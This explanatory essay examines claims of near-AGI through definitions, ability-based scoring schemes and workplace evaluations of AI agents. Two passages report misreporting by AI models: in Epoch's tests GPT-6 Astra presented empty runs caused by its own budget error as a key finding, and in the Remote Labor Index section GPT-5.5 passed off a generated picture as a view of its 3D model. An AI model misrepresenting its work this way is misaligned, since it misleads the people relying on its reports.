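# The breadth of human cognition in machines, and how claims of near-AGI are tested

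## What does it mean to say that no machine has the breadth of human cognition?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks, which people and how well, and researchers disagree about whether anyone has built such a machine. One long-standing argument that nobody has starts from what ordinary people can do. An adult with no special talent can hold a conversation, find the way home from an unfamiliar street, notice that a friend is annoyed and learn a new card game in an evening. According to the argument, no existing machine can do or learn everything in that range, so none has the breadth of human cognition. Breadth here means how many different kinds of mental task a system can do or learn, not how well it does any one of them. People who argue this way often add that claims of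 being close to AGI are frequently wishful and sometimes fraudulent, but that is a separate charge and needs its own evidence.

### Models, agents and tests

The machines at issue today are mostly large language models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text by having them predict the next word and correcting bad predictions. Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that predicting well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Training on this one task therefore produces a system that can translate, summarise or answer questions about chemistry. Until 2024 developers improved their models mainly by adding text and computing power. They then began to build "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), these were the first language models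 to show any ability on simple puzzles unlike those in their training data.

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it act. The model calls a tool (a function that, say, searches the web or runs code), receives the result, chooses the next step, and continues until it completes the task or stops without finishing it. "Agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which emphasizes doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which emphasizes that the model directs its own process and choice of tools.

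A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a good example because it requires so little prior knowledge. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, without words, numbers or familiar symbols. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player must work them out by pressing a few keys or clicking on cells and seeing what happens. The score depends on how many actions the player needs, so blind trial and error scores poorly.

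To judge whether a score is good, testers need a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. It set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who finished that level, which excludes those who did not. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that nine of thirteen players completed every level of one game, but only two of twelve completed every level of another. When the foundation reports that humans can solve all of the games, it is therefore describing people collectively, not any one person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, would instead draw the baseline from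 a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

The remaining piece of equipment is the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory between steps and how its input is managed. It can matter as much as the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports one OpenAI model's scores in two harnesses. In the standard harness, where the model kept only the notes it chose to carry forward, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long histories, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

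### Breadth is not depth

Breadth and depth are separate measurements, and a machine can gain a great deal of one without gaining any of the other. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person but does nothing else. The first large language models, which Musser describes as barely articulate but general, could answer questions on nearly any subject, but poorly.

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether breadth alone is enough for AGI. That year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that chatbots already were AGIs, since they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, replied that generality has to come with performance, and that a model which can write code or do mathematics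 but is not reliably correct is not yet general enough. They judged the chatbots of September 2023 competent at short essays and simple programming, but well below that at mathematics and factual accuracy. Researchers now call this unevenness a jagged profile, in which a model exceeds human ability at some tasks but fails at others that most people find easy.

### From Gubrud to the companies

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud worried that automated weapons production would set off an arms race, and he used the term for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are usable wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. He added that they need not be conscious or resemble a brain. What mattered to him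 was whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft, or planning a battle.

Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), the researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love the suggestion but liked the others less, and that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

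Some researchers coined the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because they felt their colleagues had given up on broadly capable machines in favour of winning single games, as IBM's Deep Blue had done when it beat the world chess champion in 1997. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gives this account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. In the same article, Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School remembers the term as a put-down of everyone working on narrower problems. Mitchell also describes how its meaning changed. Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast of a generally intelligent machine had included greasing a car and having a fight. When robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, common definitions dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a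 computer with an internet connection.

Companies then adopted the term as a goal. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in economic terms, but the company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as "generally smarter than humans", which is a different test and not obviously an easier one. *Our principles*, which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published in April 2026, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI. By September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent, many people were using the term for what researchers used to call superintelligence, a machine well beyond human level.

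### Four definitions side by side

Current arguments about AGI rely mostly on four definitions. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The ARC Prize Foundation defines it as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use a grid of breadth and performance instead of a single threshold, and grade general systems from "Emerging" (roughly an unskilled person) through "Competent" to "Superhuman". They think "Competent" is closest to what most people have meant by AGI.

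| Definition | What counts | Compared with whom | How much of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Economically valuable work | Humans, not further specified | Most |
| ARC Prize | Acquiring new skills | A human learner | Any skill, at human efficiency |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten areas of mental ability, without physical skills | A well-educated adult | All ten |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | Non-physical tasks, including learning new ones | The median adult who has the skill in question | Most |

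Economic value leaves out abilities that nobody pays for directly, and Morris and colleagues doubt that it captures everything people mean by intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* raises a more basic objection, arguing that measured skill is a poor proxy for intelligence because a developer with unlimited training data can raise it task by task without making the system any better at handling what it has not seen.

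The grid compares a machine on each task only with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a "Competent" machine must write English as well as the median fluent writer, program as well as the median programmer, and so on through most of the list. If the list includes many specialised skills, hardly any individual would qualify as "Competent". Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by explicitly setting the standard at one educated person's abilities, not the combined expertise of all educated people.

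The same machine can meet one definition of AGI and fail another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based purely on task performance, but not under the approaches of Morris and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues or the ARC Prize Foundation. The economic definition could not settle the claim without data on machines replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts are open to challenge, but the overall disagreement is hard to dismiss. More capability data would not remove it, because the definitions measure different things.

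### The shortfall argument

The argument from human breadth, here called the shortfall argument, can be stated in four lines.

1. An ordinary adult can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of mental tasks.
2. To have human breadth, a machine must match people throughout that range.
3. Every existing machine fails somewhere in the range.
4. Therefore no existing machine has human breadth.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Outstanding performance in one area does not refute it, because a machine that proves a famous theorem but cannot remember what its user told it last week still has a gap. Burnell and colleagues, who are not hostile to AGI, agree that a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten mental faculties they list cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

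The argument does not measure how far machines are from AGI. Its fourth line follows whether they have one gap or a thousand, so it cannot alone refute somebody who says that AGI is close. The examples behind premise 3, that every machine fails somewhere, also go out of date. In 2024 *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* illustrated the point with one system that writes bedtime stories and a different one that beats everybody at Go. In March 2026 the example might have been ARC-AGI-3, where the best models scored below 1%. Six months later, new scores had made that a poor example, although the ARC Prize Foundation did not treat them as proof of AGI. Premise 3 may well still be true, but anyone who relies on it has to keep finding current failures.

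Critics can resist the argument in four places.

Whether a machine has the breadth of human cognition depends on which tasks count. One of the five tests of AGI proposed by Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. A chatbot fails this test, but Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to measure the mind, so on their view the failure is irrelevant. The answer also depends on whose abilities count. If the range includes everything that some person can do, a machine can fall short on a puzzle game that ten of twelve human players also failed to finish. That game and most of mathematics drop out if the range includes only what nearly every adult can do.

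OpenAI and Morris and colleagues both write "most" rather than "all", which makes premise 2 false as it stands, because a machine could have several real gaps and still qualify. The usual defence of "most" is that people have gaps too. Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, says that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people, because some abilities work against others. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning. A defender of the argument can answer that premise 1 concerns a range ordinary adults share, which nobody has to be good at everything to cover. But someone then has to define that range, and the definition tends to include "most" again.

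Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, rather than the model alone, because people use the whole system and outsiders often cannot separate its parts. They admit that a model would then count as more intelligent whenever somebody wrote better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Internet access also turns a test of historical memory into a test of searching. The ARC Prize Foundation now publishes results from both of its harnesses, but believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the plainer one.

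Breadth can be judged by what a system can already do or by what it can learn. Premise 1 credits people with both, since few adults could file a patent or read Finnish without training. Machines are harder to judge because most of their learning happens before release, when developers train them. A model can also pick up a pattern from examples in a conversation, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted as learning. Burnell and colleagues require the system to gain new knowledge and skills and retain them over time, an ability usually called continual learning. On a strict learning test, a machine could perform every task on a list and still fall short if its developers had trained it on each one. A machine that failed many of the tasks could still have human breadth if it could learn them about as quickly as a person would.

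## How can a machine's breadth be measured against a person's?

Measuring a machine's breadth requires a list of abilities to test. Psychologists have been building such a list for people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on very different ones. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained the pattern. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

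Much of the remaining variation also has a pattern. Researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for groups of tests whose scores correlate especially closely, and they treat each group as evidence of a distinct ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges a century of these results in three layers. General ability is at the top, broad abilities such as working memory and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) are in the middle, and dozens of narrow skills, such as searching a picture for a shape, are at the bottom. Most of the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

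### Ten domains, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues turned CHC into a score for machines. They kept ten domains, made each worth 10 points, and defined a total of 100 as AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six more domains in the human taxonomy, mostly sensory and motor, that Hendrycks and colleagues left out.

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, each worth a set number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what somebody else believes), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation (inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt). Many of the questions are easy for people. One asks whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and another asks the model what it discussed with a particular person yesterday.

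The framework describes tasks instead of providing a fixed exam. A grader decides whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues, who graded two OpenAI models themselves, expect graders to disagree sometimes and to publish their own estimates.

| Domain | Some of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
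| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, spotting typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information between sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
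| Visual processing | Interpreting, reasoning about and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading speed, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's from two years earlier, but the scores in three domains did not change. Neither model could store new memories, both got 0 of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, and GPT-5 was no faster than GPT-4 on any task the graders counted.

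In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November, still used the 2025 figures. The 57% therefore describes a model from 2025 and should not be taken as the score of the strongest systems at the end of 2026.

### What one zero does to an average

Multiplying GPT-5's points by ten puts every domain on a scale from 0 to 100. In the order of the table, the scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. They add up to 570, so the ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 57.

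The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Because one of the scores is 0, the mean is 0 whatever the other nine are. If GPT-5 had been perfect at everything except storing memories, its arithmetic mean would have been 90 and its geometric mean would still have been 0. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a nearly identical system, with 90% overall and 0 for memory storage, and say that a form of amnesia would severely limit it.

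However, the geometric mean also behaves oddly when a score is near zero. Raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 1 would lift the geometric mean from 0 to about 39, but the arithmetic mean only from 57 to 57.1. Neither change seems to reflect the value of so small an improvement in memory.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something in between. The objection to the arithmetic mean is that it lets strength in one domain pay for weakness in another, although reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on storage. Fourati uses a formula that can be more or less forgiving:

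M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how far a strength may offset a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still on low scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, M(p) approaches the lowest of the ten scores. That limit is the shortfall argument in numerical form, since it makes a system only as general as its worst domain. Fourati considers the limit too blunt to be useful, because it changes only when the worst domain improves, and instead averages M(p) over the range from −1 to 1:

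C = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

On this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati also simulated a successor to GPT-5 with a storage score of 30 and everything else unchanged. With the ten scores above, that change raises the arithmetic mean from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from 0 to 54, so a measure of this kind gives developers a strong incentive to improve a model's worst domain.

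Some of the numbers depend on how Fourati handles zero scores. The paper replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth to keep the formula usable, so it reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 when the true value is 0. (Fourati also starts from a total of 58, not 57.) A floor ten times smaller would reduce the 16 to about 13 without any change in GPT-5. The headline figure of 24% depends less on the floor, since the ten scores above give about 22% without one.

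Deciding where to apply the penalty is harder. When Fourati also applies it within domains, GPT-5's hearing score falls from 60 to nearly 0 because the model earned nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing speech sounds. Fourati concludes that even 24% is generous. The result could equally mean that the penalty is too severe within domains, since an adult who transcribes speech perfectly but cannot keep a beat would also score close to 0 for hearing.

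Fourati offers some outside support for the measure. GPT-5's 24% is fairly close to the scores of about 10% and 18% that two versions of the model got on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of difficult reasoning problems. This evidence is weak because a percentage on a puzzle set depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, so there is no particular reason for it to match a measure of breadth.

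### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier attempts, including the ten-domain score, neither cover all of human cognition nor compare machines robustly with actual people. Their alternative draws on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as intelligence testing. It includes eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches). Two more, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

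Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each of ten faculties. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools, to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten percentiles as a profile.

Burnell and colleagues set five requirements for the tasks:

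- Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness.
- Test items should be held out, meaning private, so that no system has trained on them.
- An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
- The tasks should range from easy to hard for people, partly because some things that people find easy defeat machines.
- Each faculty needs tasks in several formats, since quirks of one format can raise or lower a score artificially.

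The requirements exclude much of what developers usually report. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient because many of the good ones are public and few cover attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition.

They say a system that scores below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. Every percentile also needs a margin of error, because the tasks may be poor or may not isolate the intended faculty, and the same model can give very different answers to the same question.

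If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities correlate, so the true share must be larger, but it would still be well below half. By the same reasoning, most adults would be classed as having "significant cognitive weaknesses". The profile is still useful for finding a machine's gaps, but a gap relative to the median is not by itself evidence that the machine is narrower than a typical person.

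### Tests built on it since

The profiles in the DeepMind paper describe hypothetical systems. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 competition with Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, to obtain the missing tests. Entrants had a month to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in coverage.

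In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the entrant zxsimon describes submitting two benchmarks with a partner, one for metacognition and one for executive functions, and winning a prize for the second. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece from nocode.tech, reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints from an online forum that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. The piece does not examine that entry's tasks, so it is poor evidence about whether the benchmark works, but it does illustrate why the framework calls for an independent audit. The competition produced tests of single faculties, and a full profile would still need human baselines for all ten.

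In November 2026 Google released another, narrower evaluation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) presents 544 prompts that test how reliable language models are. Such a test can expose failures that a high average hides, but it does not place a model on a scale of human ability.

### Do human categories fit machines?

Psychologists can use a short test to estimate a broad ability because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. We have less reason to expect this of machines. GPT-5 earned full marks for working memory with text and none with sound. A tester who inferred its working memory from the written tasks alone would have greatly overestimated it.

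Krakauer treated 39 language models as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests, then examined the correlations between scores. Among the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, a single factor explained 90% of the variation, far more than in people. But the models are not a random sample. Each developer builds on its previous models and trains on much the same text as its rivals, so older models do badly at everything and newer ones do well at everything. This alone produces strong correlations, so the result does not necessarily mean that language models are more uniformly "general" than humans.

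The common factor in models' scores may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The second figure rests on only four models, and Krakauer calls such results provisional. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. None tests hearing or memory from one day to the next, so even a strong common factor across them doesn't rule out a score of zero on those abilities.

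This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a machine's general intelligence from a few tests. It matters less for the ten-domain score, which uses CHC mainly as a list of things educated people can do and checks each one separately. Burnell and colleagues explicitly take that position, with a framework that concerns what a system accomplishes and is neutral about how. They call the taxonomy a starting point, and expect that some parts of human cognition won't matter for machines and that machines will have abilities people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings by laser.

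Another advantage of borrowing the list from psychology, according to Aguilera Briones, is that the domains were settled in advance, so nobody can quietly drop one after a favoured model fails it. However, the century of research behind CHC covers only the structure of human abilities, not the recent choices about how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them and what counts as a pass. A machine could also cover all ten domains and still be brittle, because they do not require it to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

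Another approach compares the answers of people and machines directly, without dividing cognition into categories. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 258 experiments from 100 psychology papers, most of them on everyday reasoning about objects and people, and gave them to 50 language models with closely matched instructions. Many of the questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, have no correct answer. The researchers therefore measured how well the models' average answers tracked people's average answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best models reached 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other half gave figures between 0.92 and 0.95.

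Newer and larger models resembled people more closely, but this resemblance improved much more slowly than their performance in mathematics or programming. The result shows that models that match people on exams can still differ considerably from them in ordinary judgement. It does not show that the models judge worse, because a model that avoided a common human bias would also score lower on resemblance. The newest models in the study date from April 2026.

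### Weights and exclusions

Giving ten domains 10 points each treats all ten as equally important. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a slow system can still learn and reason, whereas a system that stores nothing cannot build on experience. Reynolds proposes weighting each ability by how strongly it correlates with general intelligence in people and how much the other abilities depend on it. An illustrative set of weights gives reasoning 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, working memory and literacy 12% each, vision and hearing 8% each, memory storage and retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%.

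Applied to the 2025 scores, these weights raise GPT-5 from 57 to about 64 and GPT-4 from 27 to about 30. The increases fit poorly with the objection, because Reynolds's main example of an intolerable gap is memory storage, and the proposed weights reduce the penalty for a zero there. They favour the academic abilities at which language models are best. Reynolds describes the weights as open to revision and recommends reporting both totals. The example suggests that reweighting alone cannot solve the problem, because any weighted average still lets strengths offset a zero.

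Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the criticism of their total. They chose equal weights to prioritize breadth, but they call this one of many possible configurations and warn that the total can hide a critical failure. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which fits Fourati's formula better than their own sum.

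The choice of domains matters as much as the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out bodily skills, but this is hard to do consistently. Their speed domain awards points for reaction time and for moving a mouse pointer, both of which depend partly on equipment. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot in their generation faculty and mention touch and smell without working them out in detail. They leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but still want testers to record it. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also left speed out, GPT-5 would have scored 54 out of 90 points, or 60%.

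A perfect score in all ten domains would support a claim about breadth of cognition, but that claim would have to exclude bodily skill. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral.

### Abilities that hold together

Reynolds's deeper objection is that a list of abilities leaves out whatever keeps them together. Philosophers of science use the term "homeostatic property cluster" for a group of properties that occur together because some mechanism maintains them. A biological species is the standard example. Its members resemble one another because they share ancestry and interbreed, even though individuals vary and the species' boundaries are fuzzy. Reynolds thinks human intelligence is similar. When one ability weakens, others compensate. A tired person whose working memory is failing can concentrate on fewer things or rely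 on what they already know.

If that is right, a single round of testing can mislead. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning problems, then 30% on similar ones in a new session a day later. A conventional evaluation would record the 70%. Reynolds would also measure whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives when testers introduce delays or remove outside aids, whether the system retains what somebody taught it in an earlier session, and whether it makes fewer mistakes when it has chances to correct itself.

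To measure how well a system keeps its pattern of strengths and weaknesses, testers rerun the ten domains under each changed condition and correlate the new scores with the original ones. The index is (1 + r)/2, where r is the average of these correlations. It equals 1 if the pattern is fully preserved and 0.5 if the new scores are uncorrelated with the old. Because correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, a system whose ten scores all halved after a delay would still get a 1. The index is therefore meaningful only alongside the scores themselves.

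The ten-domain score already captures some of this. Its memory tests include questions about yesterday's conversation or last weekend's film, and GPT-5 failed them. But the score includes no check of whether a system reasons or sees as well on another day. Adding one would take little work and require no assumptions about how the system works inside. The claim that intelligence is a cluster is more speculative, but the case for retesting does not depend on it.

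### What belongs to the system being tested

All these scores depend on the harness, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 do. The problem is harder to see with batteries of ability tests, because the harness software can supply the ability being tested.

Memory is the clearest example of a weakness that developers work around. They often compensate for a model's inability to store anything by giving it a very large context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and supplying the relevant history each time. They compensate for invented facts by letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Long contexts require a lot of computation and do not scale to weeks of accumulated experience, they argue, and looking up a fact is different from having learned from events. Reynolds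 would remove the aids before testing, arguing that a retrieval score obtained with a database attached measures the database rather than the model.

Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, and judge memory by how well the system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. To keep the comparison fair, they would give the human participants the same tools. This works well for a search engine or a calculator, but less well for memory, because people cannot set aside their own memory during a test.

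Both positions are defensible. Testing a product as sold helps someone decide whether to rely on it, but finding out whether the machine itself has learned to remember requires testing it without the notes. The choice can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If a grader gave GPT-5 full marks for memory storage because the software around it kept a searchable record of every conversation, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 67 and its geometric mean from 0 to 61.

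## What can people do that the strongest machines of late 2026 still cannot?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of computer-security skills, according to the programmer Simon Willison. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), a diagnostic system got 83% of very hard simulated cases right, compared with 36% for general physicians.

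The same generation of models fails at work that looks much easier, and the shortfall argument depends on those failures.

### A research group tests its own jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six leading models on its staff's everyday work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded each result against a list of what it expects from a person doing the same job. The score is the share of items met, and at 100% Epoch would be content to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%.

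Work that scores 65% still fails the task. If a job has twenty requirements, the work leaves seven unmet, and somebody has to identify them before using it. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected every one of these submissions or sent it back for revision if it had come from an employee. The score also doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, the models produced promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

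In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot study of other language models. It set their token budget, which limits how much text a model can process or produce, too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Its failure to suspect the setup after so many empty results was worse than the original mistake, which anyone could make.

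The models generally did better at clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than at jobs that call for judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its graphic style, but the model still crammed too much information into its chart. An Epoch designer with the same assignment made a clean, simple one. These results fit the early September prediction in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that Astra, though impressive, would have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

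Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the evaluation and now partly automates it in daily work. Removing the task is sensible for Epoch but makes later averages harder to interpret. If testers remove each task once models master it, the average can stay at 65% while models take over more and more of the work.

The evaluation grew out of a smaller trial in February 2026. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho tried the best agents of the time on three tasks from his own work, picked partly because they were likely to be hard for AI. The agents failed all three, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Both trials used Epoch's standards, and a less demanding employer might accept some work that Epoch would send back.

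### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance assignments in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. According to Epoch AI, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. Scale AI reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200. The mean is at least 25 hours, so a minority of long projects accounts for much of the total time.

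An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good, with no partial credit for work that falls short.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, describes three of the projects, and none of Claude Fable 5's attempts at them was good enough for a client to accept as finished. One client wanted a 3D model and photorealistic images of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5 made the best attempt of the three models shown, but the ring's prongs were crudely rounded. Another client supplied a recorded voiceover and wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. A third wanted a floor plan,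 furniture layouts and images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's 3D model of the bathroom was malformed, and GPT-5.5 passed off a picture from an image generator as a view of it.

| Date | Leading agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2025 | Best agent at the time | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before the July 2026 update | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
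| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figure from Anthropic's published comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% there and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, each about half the November figure. The best model still fell short of the professional on 141 projects.

Some of the improvement comes from better equipment. In January, when scores were in the low single digits, The Washington Post (2026) described a project that called for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and short clips showing their design. No system produced acceptable work, and one agent's earbuds looked different from clip to clip. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that agents failed partly because they did not use the tools a human expert would. For its July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with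 more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it found the result acceptable or the budget ran out. This seems fair, since professionals have good software too, but the table therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

Agents are also poor at judging this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to agree overall with human verdicts on four older systems. But it passed far too many of the newer models' projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. To catch the bathroom trick, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the geometry, which requires the same computer skills that agents lack when doing the projects.

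Even a perfect score would not show that agents could replace the people who do these jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. The client has already decided what to ask for, and the work doesn't require dealing with colleagues or remembering earlier projects.
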